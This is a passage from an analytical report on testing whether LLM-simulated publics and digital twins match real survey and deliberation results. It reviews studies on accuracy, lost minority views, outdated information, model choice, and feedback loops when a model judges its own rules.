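In setting values for AI, the Collective Intelligence Project has so far focused on testing simulations. It runs Global Dialogues, in which real people around the world answer questions about AI and discuss them online. Its *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that six rounds in 2025 drew over 10,000 participants from more than 70 countries, and that Meta and Cohere, among others, used the findings.

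*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, published by the Collective Intelligence Project in December 2025, describes how the organisation uses these answers to test models. A model receives a description of a group, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and some of the group's real answers. Those answers might show that 70% of the group find an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable. The model then predicts what share of the group chose each answer to a question it has not seen, such as whether an emotional bond with an AI chatbot is acceptable. The organisation compares the prediction with the group's actual answers.

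Despite the name, these twins represent groups rather than individuals. The model predicts percentages, much like the overall estimates that Pew decided not to use. A good score would support using the model to estimate how young urban women divide on a question, but not to represent an individual woman in a simulated mini-public.

Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, argues that because AI systems increasingly simulate people's responses for use in decisions, somebody has to check which communities they misrepresent. In announcing the framework, the organisation also envisages institutions using models that pass the tests to explore policy questions and find points of consensus. The framework was then still a pilot, and the announcement gave no scores. The organisation planned to extend it to more regions in 2026 and make it a standard part of model evaluation. Real people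 must still answer each new test question before a model's prediction can be scored.

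## Testing whether simulated answers match real ones, minority views included

An organiser can test a simulated public by putting the same questions to real people and comparing the answers. National percentages are the easiest to compare, but they can match while much else is wrong. If 60% of real people and 60% of personas want a chatbot not to share its opinion on abortion, the simulation may still have put the wrong people on each side. It may also have left out everyone with a less common view.

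### The overall result

Researchers usually measure accuracy by the average error, which is the mean gap in percentage points between the shares of simulated and real participants who give each answer. Pew compared its digital twins with the panel members they were modeled on, using nearly 300 questions. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) report an average error of 12 points, and errors above 15 points on about 28% of the questions. By comparison, two random samples of 1,000 real people would differ by about 2 points on average on a question that divides the public evenly.

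The models had little chance to copy published results. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the team began simulating two of the three surveys the day after the human answers came in.

One question was whether the United States or China gains more from their trade. Among real Americans, 42% said China, 24% said both gain equally, 10% said the United States and 19% weren't sure. Pew Research Center reported that the twins chose China 98% of the time. The twins' share for China is off by 56 points, and the average error over the four answers is about 27 points.

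An average error depends partly on how many answers a question offers. If a model moves 24 of every 100 people from one answer to another, the average error is 24 points on a yes/no question but 9.6 points on a question with five answers, because the other three shares are still right. An organiser planning a yes/no vote on an AI rule should ask for the average error on yes/no questions, which may well be larger than Pew's 12 points. Even a 12-point error could turn 46% real support into a simulated majority of 58%.

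The organiser also needs to know how well a crude guess would have done. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues put eight policy questions from two national surveys to 640 Korean personas, who had to choose between two positions on each. When OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answered for the personas, the simulated shares differed from the survey results by an average of 31 percentage points. For five other models, the average error was between 23 and 31 points. Guessing a 50–50 split on all eight questions would have given an average error of about 9 points.

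Part of that gap could come from the format. The human surveys mostly asked people to rank five to nine options, and the team converted the rankings into two positions. But when the personas received the original questionnaire, their answers were still off by 31 points on the seven questions the team could compare.

Simulated respondents also admit uncertainty less often than real people. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), real people chose "not sure" 16% of the time when it was offered and twins chose it 4% of the time, even though the twins' instructions said that not knowing was realistic. On a factual question about the First Amendment, 98% of twins correctly picked freedom of the press, against 52% of real adults. Many people have presumably never considered whether a chatbot should volunteer an opinion on abortion. A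 simulation would tend to record votes for them anyway, so the organiser would not learn that the public needed more information before deciding.

### How minority views disappear

A simulation can erase a minority even when the model estimates its size correctly. If 70% of a group want a chatbot to decline to give its opinion on abortion, the model may correctly give each persona a 70% chance of wanting that. But if the organiser records only each persona's most likely answer, the simulated group will be unanimous.

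The consensus rule then uses the wrong votes. The table applies the Polis formula to two opinion groups of 500 people each, assuming that everyone votes and that each simulated group gives its most likely answer.

| Real support in the two groups | Real total and Polis score | Simulated total and Polis score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 70%, score 0.49 | 100%, score 0.996 |
| 70% and 45% | 57.5%, score 0.31 | 50%, score 0.002 |

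In the first row, a rule that would miss a 75% threshold passes unanimously. In the second, a moderate difference between the groups becomes total opposition, and the statement drops to the bottom of the ranking.

Treating each group as a bloc can also reverse a majority. If a rule has 55% support in three of five equal-sized groups and 20% in the other two, real support is 41%. The simulated figure is 60%, because the method counts everyone in the first three groups as a supporter and everyone else as an opponent.

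Simulations are most likely to miss a minority view that is spread thinly across the population. If 8% of every group object to a rule on religious grounds, a model that gives each simulated person their group's most likely answer will produce no objectors. More detail about each person helps only if it lets the model identify the objectors.

Pew's twins had detailed profiles, yet uncommon views still went missing.

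| Answer | Real US adults | Pew's twins |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's influence has stayed the same in recent years | 33% | 92% |
| Canada has been getting weaker | 23% | 77% |
| Has visited ten or more foreign countries | 13% | 1% |
| Abortion should be illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |

Pew Research Center found that every answer to every question in the human surveys was chosen by someone. In the simulation, 47% of questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. Some of these answers were common among real adults. On whether Trump stands up for what he believes in, 14% of real adults said "not too well" and another 21% said "not at all well", but no twin chose either.

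The last row of the table matters for a rule about chatbots and abortion. People who want abortion banned in all cases may feel strongly about what a chatbot tells their children, but none of the 6,700 twins would have represented them.

An organiser can measure lost variety by comparing how often two members of a group agree in the real and simulated answers. If the shares choosing each answer are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that two people picked at random give the same answer is *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … This chance is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%, in the 70–30 group and 100% in its simulated version.

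Jang and colleagues compared real Koreans with GPT-6-sol personas on three environmental questions that each asked for a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two real Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of choices 4% to 8% of the time. Two personas matched in the same way did so 46% to 47% of the time, even though each persona had its own life story. On the question with nine options, real respondents chose all 36 possible pairs and the personas chose 19.

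The team normally used the setting at which a model gives its most likely answer, so some of this sameness probably has the same cause. For the two-position questions, Jang and colleagues also tried drawing answers at random, which might restore some variety, but the average gap from the real surveys stayed at 31 points.

### Differences between groups

The organiser should next check whether the simulation correctly shows which groups favour a rule more than others. Jang and colleagues compared pairs of groups, such as men and women or younger and older people, on each question. In 110 comparisons where the real survey showed a difference, the personas matched its direction 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference 10 times, which is about as accurate as tossing a coin.

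Many of the real differences were small and could have been chance variation in the human surveys. But among the 39 comparisons where the difference exceeded 5 points, the personas got 14 right and 19 backwards. For example, personas aged 60 and over were the least likely of any age group to want the government to protect the environment through stricter penalties rather than voluntary effort, but real Koreans of that age were more likely to want penalties than people under 30.

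Other researchers have also found the size of group differences unreliable. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's twins tended to exaggerate them. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by the polling company Verasight, found the opposite with a twin system called THESEUS, which pulled every party group towards an even split. The error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but only 6.6 for the whole sample. When a model understates support in one party and overstates it in the other, the errors partly cancel, so an organiser who checks only the total will miss them.

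Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models shrank group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, so an organiser can't correct them all by the same factor. Assigning every group the survey's overall average answer would have been more accurate than asking the models to answer as members of each group. A developer who uses personas to learn what poorer users want from a chatbot could therefore get a less accurate picture than the national figure alone would give.

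The errors are larger for some groups than for others. Ratto found the models less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. Pew's simulation was especially inaccurate for Black adults and Republicans. For example, it overstated approval of Trump among his 2024 voters by 15 points. Checking only groups usually considered disadvantaged would have missed the errors for Republicans.

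Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, suggest that models can misrepresent a group because online text seldom records who wrote it. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore draw on what sighted people have written about blindness. The researchers tested four models in studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to its members' own answers. If a model stood in for blind people in a process on AI rules, its answers might describe the help that sighted people imagine blind users want.

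Checking simulated answers for small groups takes many real respondents. A group that makes up 5% of the population has about 50 members in a random sample of 1,000, which gives a margin of error of 14 points. Getting that down to 5 points takes about 385 members, which would require a random sample of 7,700 people. Recruiting extra members of the group is cheaper. Pew kept every Asian respondent for a similar reason when it cut its January sample to save money.

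### Accuracy for individuals

Some of the most encouraging results come from testing how well digital twins predict a particular person's answers. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported that twins built from interviews reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US study, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

The 85% figure is the twins' accuracy divided by people's consistency with their own earlier answers, not the share of answers the twins got right. Researchers make this adjustment because people often answer the same question differently on another day, and a twin can't be expected to predict someone better than they predict themselves. For the twins built from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports 72% accuracy on answers held back from the model and 88% relative accuracy, which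 implies that people were about 82% consistent with themselves.

The adjustment is reasonable, but a simulation can score highly while missing every minority view. In the group where 70% favour a rule, a simulation in which everyone favours it is right about 70% of the individuals. If people give the same answer twice 82% of the time, its relative accuracy is 70/82, or 85%. Park's twins did better than versions given only demographic facts, so the interviews added information about individuals. An organiser should ask how a simulation compares with demographic-only versions, and with a model that gives everyone the most common answer.

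Twins have done much worse on unfamiliar material. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* warns that the early successes came from a narrow set of known surveys and experiments, some of which may have been described in the models' training data. It describes 19 new pre-registered studies, whose plans the researchers published before collecting the data. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between twins' answers and those of their human counterparts was 0.20. Squaring that correlation suggests that a twin's answer accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no personal information.

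An organiser might still use twins to estimate a national percentage if errors about individuals cancel out, but would have much less reason to tell the retired farmer in Ohio that his twin had voted on his behalf.

### Where simulations do well

Simulations have come close to real polls on some questions. THESEUS was within 2.1 points on Trump's approval rating and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, an earlier simulation came within four points on frequently asked political questions, but its errors averaged 10 points for subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest ones.

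Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulations look bad. StatSocial, which sells simulations, has the opposite interest. It claims an average error of 3.3 points for its digital twins, compared with 5 to 6 for ordinary opt-in panels (StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?*). It checked the twins against published figures from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, which a model may have seen in training, so a close match could reflect memory rather than an ability to predict opinion.

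Presidential approval is an easy question for a model because news reports repeat the figure constantly and a person's party predicts most of the answer. Even so, Pew's twins overstated Trump's approval by 9 points in January 2026. Including party in a person's description also explains much of the early success at predicting votes, as in the 2023 work by Argyle's team, where the model's predictions matched how people had voted 90% of the time.

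Questions about AI rules usually lack these advantages. Pollsters rarely ask whether a chatbot should give its opinion on abortion, and the parties have no well-known positions on that question. A simulation's errors on new and less prominent questions are therefore a better guide for an organiser than its errors on presidential approval.

Elections offer a stricter test than old polls, because a model forecasting an upcoming election can't have memorized the result. For the 2026 midterms, Verasight created 1,000 personas in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races and had GPT-6-sol estimate their votes five weeks before election day. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares the forecasts with preliminary results. The forecasts missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points on a measure that gives extra weight to large misses,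 while polling averages from the same day missed by 6.4. The simulation picked 9 of the 14 winners, one fewer than the polls.

That is a respectable result for a method that interviewed nobody about these races. An 8-point miss on the margin is about a 4-point miss on each candidate's share, because each vote that switches sides changes the margin by two. With 14 races, a difference of one correct winner is weak evidence of which method is better. Unlike the Korean personas, these also got the direction of most demographic divides right, though they understated the size of those divides. The largest errors were for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

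But the simulation depended heavily on real data. Verasight adjusted its personas to match the 2024 election results and Pew's latest figures on party membership. An organiser simulating a vote on an AI rule has no comparable data to start from, because no past election shows how a state divides on a chatbot's behaviour.

A simulation of the 2026 House elections did worse. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave personas invented life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. The simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. This was a single week's estimate, and they compared it with polls rather than votes. If the House polls leaned Republican by as much as the Senate polls did, the true error would be smaller but would still favour the Democrats. Verasight's Senate forecasts, by contrast,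 were too Republican by 5.7 points on average. An organiser therefore can't assume that simulations always lean the same way and subtract a standard correction.

Simulating more respondents does little to reduce the error either. Raising the number of THESEUS respondents from 500 to 5,000 cut the error from 6.8 points to 6.7. With a random sample of real people, the same increase would cut the margin of error from about 4.4 points to 1.4. That margin measures error due to chance in who gets picked, whereas the simulation's error comes mostly from the model. A seller who quotes a margin of error based on the number of personas therefore gives a false impression of accuracy.

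### How much the organiser's choices change the answer

A simulated public depends on choices that the people it represents never see, including which model generates the answers. Pew ran the same 6,700 twins through the January survey twice, once with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and once with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The average errors were similar, 13.3 and 11.4 points, but the two models produced different pictures of the country's opinions.

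| Opinion | Real answers | Opus twins | GPT twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| Most big issues have clear solutions | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Republicans who say their party's members of Congress need not support Trump's policies when they disagree | 61% | 81% | 27% |

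Neither model was reliably better on any type of question, so an organiser would have no basis for using one for politics and the other for social issues. The models also differed in the strength of the opinions they gave their twins. According to Pew Research Center, GPT tended to choose answers at the ends of a scale, such as "extremely", while Opus tended to choose answers in the middle. In the simulated quadratic voting that Leike considered, where people cast more votes on what matters most to them, changing the model could therefore change the result even if no twin switched sides.

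The format of the question can matter as much as the model. Jang and colleagues asked whether South Korea should give priority to renewable energy or to recycling technology. Among real respondents, 51% favoured renewables. Among GPT-6-sol personas, 12% favoured renewables when choosing between two plain statements, but 94% did when given the original questionnaire, which had eight options to rank. When the personas had only demographic details and no life stories, the two-statement result rose from 12% to 76%. An organiser could defend any of these set-ups, yet the choice between them can reverse which technology the public appears to prefer.

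Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, compared 252 ways of setting up a simulation. The set-ups varied widely in quality, and those that did well on one measure often did badly on another. For example, a set-up that ranks individuals correctly might still get the spread of answers wrong. An organiser therefore can't assume that a set-up that passes one test will pass the others.

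A set-up that passes today may also fail later. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, had ChatGPT personas rate their feelings towards social groups and compared the ratings with those of real respondents to a US election survey. The averages looked similar, but the personas' answers varied much less. The same prompt also gave different results over three months. Companies update their chatbots, sometimes without saying exactly what changed, so the organiser needs to record the model version and repeat the tests whenever the version changes.

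With so many defensible options, an organiser can get the answer it wants without inventing anything. It could try both of Pew's models on an abortion question, see that one shows majority support for legal abortion and the other doesn't, and publish the result it prefers. Even an honest organiser might stop adjusting the prompt once the result looked plausible.

The remedy is to choose the set-up before simulating the vote that matters. The organiser can adjust the model, prompt and format using real answers to one set of questions, then test the final version on a second set it has not used. Pew tried out configurations on its January survey, so its later surveys are a cleaner test of its method. The second set should resemble the coming vote. For an AI rule, that means new questions about chatbots with the same number of possible answers as the vote. The organiser should also publish the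 results from every version it ran, so readers can tell whether a simulated majority depended on the choice of model.

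## Testing whether a simulated public changes its mind as people do

A simulation that matches the public in January can be wrong by June, even if the organiser leaves the model and prompt unchanged, because people change their minds. They do so in response to events, such as a war or a chatbot scandal, and sometimes after discussing a question. An organiser who wants to keep using a simulated public needs it to follow both kinds of change.

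### The date of the model and the date of the profile

A language model learns from text people wrote before its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with a mid-2025 cutoff has learned from people's arguments about chatbots up to then, and can only extrapolate to what they have thought since. An organiser can add later information to the prompt, but the model's general picture of who believes what stays the same.

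A digital twin also depends on when the real person answered the questions in its profile. The twins Pew Research Center built in 2026 relied on answers from 2025, including one on whether more AI in daily life is good or bad for society. Suppose a woman answered "good" and then turned against AI in February 2026, when a company announced a data centre next to her house. Her twin would still give answers favourable to AI. The "expert reflection" that GPT-5.1 wrote about her from the same profile would also rely on the outdated answer.

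Updating the model does not update the interview, or vice versa. A newer model would still use the woman's old answer, and a new interview with her would not give an old model information about how her neighbours had reacted.

### What Pew's twins missed

Pew asked about President Trump's job approval in two of the surveys that it also ran on twins, so a real change can be compared with a simulated one. The party figures in the table include people who lean towards a party.

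| Approve of Trump's job performance | Early 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 47% | 37% | 34% |
| All twins | No simulation | 46% | 46% |
| Republicans | 84% | 72% | 69% |
| Republican twins | No simulation | 88% | 88% |
| Democrats | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| Democratic twins | No simulation | 7% | 8% |

Approval had fallen to the lowest level in any of the seven surveys that Pew Research Center took from early 2025, but it looked steady in the two simulations. The three-point drop between January and April would be a weak test by itself, but the twins had also missed most of the ten-point drop during Trump's first year back in office. They did well on Democrats, whose approval had little room to fall, but their error reached 19 points among Republicans, where the large change occurred.

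The twins also did badly on several subjects that had recently been in the news.

| Answer | Real US adults | Pew's twins |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration officers may wear face coverings at work | 38% | 17% |
| The same, Republicans only | 67% | 35% |
| Approve of US military strikes against Iran | 36% | 48% |
| The same, Republicans only | 67% | 93% |
| The conflict will leave the Iranian people worse off | 36% | 55% |
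| The same, Democrats only | 56% | 94% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |
| Have heard nothing at all about data centres | 26% | 3% |

The face coverings became controversial during immigration raids in the winter of 2025–26. The conflict with Iran began on 28 February 2026, after the release of both models that Pew used, so neither could have learned about it in training. The twins presumably had to work out an opinion from the wording of the questions and the party in their profiles. They overstated party loyalty on Iran, making each party nearly unanimous, but understated it among Republicans on face coverings, showing about half the support that real Republicans expressed. An organiser therefore couldn't have corrected both results by adjusting Republican loyalty in one direction.

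Data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems, are closer to the subject of an AI constitution. About half of real adults had heard either a lot about them or nothing at all, while 94% of twins had heard "a little". The simulation left out the people most likely to have a firm view and those who needed an explanation first. Opinion was also still forming. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that views had worsened since January on matters such as the environment and energy costs, while many people remained unsure or unfamiliar with the subject. A developer who used opinions recorded in January to simulate the public in September would have started from views that people were already changing.

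### How much of the error comes from age

It is tempting to put all these misses down to old information. An organiser can separate two parts of the error with a simple sum:

error today = (simulated share − real share at the time of the snapshot) + (real share at the time of the snapshot − real share today)

The first bracket is the error the simulation would have made even with current information, and the second is the error from its information being out of date. In April, the twins overstated Trump's approval by 12 points. If their information dated from early 2025, the first bracket would be −1 and the second 13, so outdated information would account for the whole error. If it dated from October 2025, when real approval was 40%, each bracket would be 6 points. Nobody can tell from the model which date is right, because it combines text from many years with a profile from 2025.

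Age can't fully explain the error among Republicans. Their real approval was 84% in early 2025 and no higher in Pew's later surveys, but 88% of their twins approved. At least part of the error seems to come from exaggerating how closely people follow their party.

Other results also suggest that outdated information is only one of several causes of error. More than 120 of Pew's questions had appeared in at least one earlier survey. The average error on them was 12 points, the same as on all questions, and it did not depend on how much opinion had changed since Pew first asked. If outdated information were the main problem, errors should be larger where opinion had changed more. But this comparison isn't decisive, because it counts changes that the model could have learned about in training, such as a 20-point shift between 2005 and 2015 after which opinion settled. A better test would sort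 the questions by how much opinion had changed since the model's training cutoff. Pew's result does show that years of published answers to a question were not enough to make the twins accurate on it.

Pew's two models provide another reason for doubt. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the January questions on which at least one model's average error was 5 points or less, including those on Trump's approval and officers' face coverings. Claude Opus 4.6 missed both by more than that, so GPT-5.1, the older model, must have come within 5 points on each. Some of these matches may be luck, since the survey had many questions. But age alone doesn't easily explain why the newer model missed questions that the older one matched.

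Verasight's twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval, which also shows that a simulation can be up to date on a prominent question. And models make large mistakes on subjects that have been in the news and in polls for decades. GPT's twins, for example, put support for legal abortion 12 points too low.

An organiser can test for freezing by asking real people and personas the same questions on two dates, then comparing the changes. This takes more people than measuring opinion once. With separate random samples of *n* people, the margin of error on a change is about 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*), or 4.4 percentage points for two samples of 1,000. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 2,100 people on each date. Questioning the same people twice usually takes fewer, because most of them won't have changed their answer. The questions should include some on which opinion has clearly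 moved, since a simulation that never changes will look accurate on the others.

### Ways to bring a simulation up to date

| Remedy | What it updates | Whether it needs new human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Put recent news in the prompt | What the personas know | Yes, to check that they react as people do |
| Add fresh survey answers | What the model knows about a person or group | Yes, at every update |
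| Switch to a newer model | The model's general picture of opinion | Yes, to check the new model, which also has to learn from what people have said since |

The easiest remedy is to add news to the prompts. If a chatbot maker has just admitted that its product gave different opinions on abortion to different users, the organiser can add two sentences about this to every prompt. But then every persona has heard the news, whereas many real people would not have. On data centres, only 3% of twins had heard nothing, and a news summary would have reduced that to zero. The organiser could give the summary to only some of the personas, but would need a survey to know which ones.

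A simulated public also has to respond to news as people do. In a simulated Korean debate about nuclear power, described below, new information shifted simulated opinion in the wrong direction with most models.

Fresh survey answers address the problem better because they show what people think now, but they don't always improve the simulation. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes a test in which a model received people's actual voting histories and answers to a relevant question about attitudes. The results still did not consistently match the real survey, and the extra information sometimes made them less accurate. An organiser who is already surveying people also has less reason to simulate, because they could add the question they care about to the same survey. Fresh answers save money only if a few of them help predict many others.

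A newer model's later training cutoff doesn't guarantee a better simulation. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, the average error on Korean policy questions was 31 points for GPT-6-sol and 30 for the much older GPT-4.1-mini. Using bigger models did not make Verasight's twins more accurate either.

Changing models between surveys can also make opinion appear to change when it hasn't. In January, all of Pew Research Center's GPT twins were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 70% of its Opus twins. An organiser who had used GPT for one survey and Opus for the next would have reported a 30-point fall in dissatisfaction even if nobody had changed their mind. The same thing could happen on many subjects, because Pew found that the questions GPT got right were almost entirely different from those Opus got right. The organiser should run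 the old and new models on the same date and compare both with real answers before continuing the series.

A newer model also depends indirectly on human answers, because it can learn that opinion has shifted only if people have expressed their changed views in polls, arguments or elections. If pollsters replaced their respondents with simulations, later models would learn from the output of earlier ones.

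### What happens when personas discuss a question

Leike's proposal for simulated mini-publics depends on personas that change their minds for the reasons people do. Jang and colleagues tested this with their Korean personas. They put six in a group, three on each side of a policy question, and had each speak once per round for three rounds. Each persona read everything the others had said. They privately asked each persona which side it was on before the discussion and after every round.

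The results looked like deliberation. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides over the three rounds. On six of the seven questions where the group could start evenly split, it ended with a clear majority. Two other models scored the transcripts and rated the exchanges as respectful. Personas responded to each other's points more often as the rounds went on, and by the end each had given nearly twice as many separate reasons as in its opening turn.

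The team then ran the same personas again but let each one see only its own earlier statements. The groups' final positions were nearly the same as when the personas could see each other's statements. The table shows the average number of GPT-6-sol personas, out of six, that supported the first option after three rounds.

| Question | With discussion | Without seeing the others |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection or economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
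| Renewable energy or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Childcare support or a better school curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Penalties or voluntary efforts on the environment | 2.50 | 1.95 |

For five of the six models, the average difference was less than half a persona per group. The other personas' arguments did have some effect, since individual groups differed more between discussion and monologue than between two runs of the monologue. This was especially true on the question about penalties, where the personas' initial opinions were most divided. But most of the changes of opinion also happened without a discussion, so an organiser who saw half the participants change sides could easily give the discussion too much credit.

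Repeating the question did not explain the shift towards one side. When the personas answered it repeatedly without speaking, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, but the groups stayed close to an even split. Something about producing arguments seems to have moved the personas.

The side a group moved to often had little to do with where it started. On the childcare question, groups of GPT-6-luna personas who all preferred a better curriculum ended up unanimously preferring childcare support, although nobody had argued for it at the start. Jang and colleagues cite earlier work by Amir Taubenfeld and others, which found that simulated partisans in a debate drift towards the model's own position whatever their persona. The Korean results fit that pattern in part, because in most cases the groups moved to the side that most personas had already chosen in the survey, which is not always the side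 the model takes without a persona.

When the prompt that first asked a persona to speak included one line stating its starting position, the share of GPT-6-sol personas who changed sides fell from about half to almost none. In the other models, the share fell to between 1% and 27%. An organiser could therefore make a simulated public look open-minded or stubborn by omitting or including that line.

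The groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on reasoning, respect and responding to others as the groups in which many did. So outsiders who read a simulated mini-public's discussion, as Leike hoped they would, couldn't tell whether its arguments had persuaded anyone.

### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. A deliberative poll surveys the same people before and after they receive information and discuss the question. The organisers surveyed the panel at the start, after it had received presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. They released the individual answers to the first survey, which Jang and colleagues used to build 498 personas.

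Each persona had a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The team chose the records so that their mix of initial opinions, sex and age matched the panel's. The personas answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then discussed the question in 83 groups of six. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side wanted to resume construction.

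| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After talking only to themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% | Not tested |
| GPT-6-sol | 47% | 41% | 44% | 46% |
| GPT-6-luna | 70% | 63% | 45% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43% | 39% | 49% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29% | 34% | 31% | 28% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51% | 35% | 37% | 46% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89% | 61% | 43% | 49% |

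The real panel recommended finishing the reactors, but every model produced a final majority for halting them, though GPT-4.1-mini's majority was too small to rule out chance. Information slightly raised support for finishing them in the real panel and lowered it in five of the six models, by up to 28 points. Assuming that the panel would stick to its first answer would have missed its final result by 2 points, compared with 10 for the closest model.

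In the real panel, support for resuming held steady at 59% of those with a view, while the undecided share of the panel fell from 36% to 3%. Among all members, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% and support for halting from about 28% to 39%, so the two sides grew roughly in proportion to their initial size.

The simulations did better on this point. When the team offered an undecided option, the undecided share fell during the process for all six models, including from 37% to 9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On nuclear power, unlike the other policy questions, the personas also usually got the direction of differences between groups right, perhaps because their profiles included a party and the parties disagreed on the issue. Their estimates of those groups' support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

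Jang and colleagues also tested how much the source of an argument mattered by showing each persona the same statement against its position under different labels. Among GPT-6-sol personas, 93% switched sides when the statement was labelled as their own last turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, an argument attributed to another participant persuaded fewer personas than the same argument with no label. Citizens on a real panel may also distrust one another, but mini-publics exist partly so that people can hear from others unlike themselves, and a simulation whose personas discount one another's arguments would lose much of that benefit.

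Because the poll took place in 2017, the models' training data might have included the outcome. When asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. To test whether this affected the simulation, the team gave the reactors an invented name, removed the date and disguised nearby places. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real result, and three moved further from it. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45% to 19%. The disguise was imperfect, because the summaries still mentioned a well-known Korean earthquake and the original cost figures. Still, the control suggests that prior exposure to the outcome did not cause the errors and may have made some models look more accurate than they were. Testing a simulation on another famous past decision is likely to overstate its accuracy in the same way.

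The comparison covers only one real deliberation in one country, and the simulated version was much more limited. Over three days, the real panel heard from experts, asked questions and had moderators, while the personas wrote two to four sentences per turn and had profiles of only five facts. The panel members' later individual answers aren't public, so nobody can check whether a persona changed its mind when its human counterpart did. The team also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and used mostly smaller, cheaper models.

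Jang and colleagues did not test Leike's method either. Leike wanted to fine-tune a model on recordings of real deliberation, whereas they only described the participants in a prompt. Fine-tuning might teach a model when people are persuaded. A developer who claims that it does would need to repeat this comparison, including the version in which participants can't see each other. Otherwise, the model might only have learned from the transcripts to sound more like a real panel.

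### When a model judges its own rules

These two weaknesses become more serious when a simulated public votes on rules for the model that simulates it. A developer trains a model on a rule, and the model then plays the citizens who judge that rule. If the training makes those citizens more likely to approve of the rule, the developer may take their approval as a reason to keep it and train the next model on it.

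Suppose that 45% of real people want a chatbot to decline to give its opinion on abortion, but the developer adopts the rule anyway. Training on the rule leads a fifth of the personas who would have opposed it to support it, so simulated support is 56%. If the developer starts each of the next two versions from the latest simulated result instead of a new survey, and training again converts a fifth of the remaining opponents each time, simulated support rises to 65% and then 72%. Real support could meanwhile stay at 45% or drop to 30%, and the simulated figures would be the same.

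The one-fifth figure is invented, and we don't know how strongly training on a rule affects personas. There are reasons to expect some effect. OpenAI warned that earlier training had probably influenced how its Model Spec Ranker interpreted the rules, and Taubenfeld's simulated partisans drifted towards their model's position. But a persona can override the model's own choice. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol always preferred renewable energy to recycling technology, but only 12% of its Korean personas did.

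Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for a related loop, in which a chatbot learns beliefs from its users and passes them back. They use "lock-in" to mean that some beliefs become dominant and persist while the alternatives fade. Their evidence comes from a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

In the mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and from an AI adviser, which also learns from them. Each person treats the adviser's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes that person's own opinion. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the adviser learns from the inflated confidence and spreads it further. The result depends on the number of users (*m*), how much of each user's stated certainty the adviser accepts (*λ*₁), and how much of the adviser's stated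 certainty each user accepts (*λ*₂). If *m* × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ is greater than 1, confidence grows faster than new evidence can correct it, and the group never settles on the true value. With 100 users, this happens once both sides accept more than a tenth of the other's stated certainty.

That threshold is easy to cross in theory, but the proof assumes that nobody realises the adviser has learned from them and that users don't talk to each other. The proof also concerns a quantity with a true value. Whether a chatbot should share its opinion on abortion may have no true answer, so at most the mathematics shows how people could become too sure of an answer.

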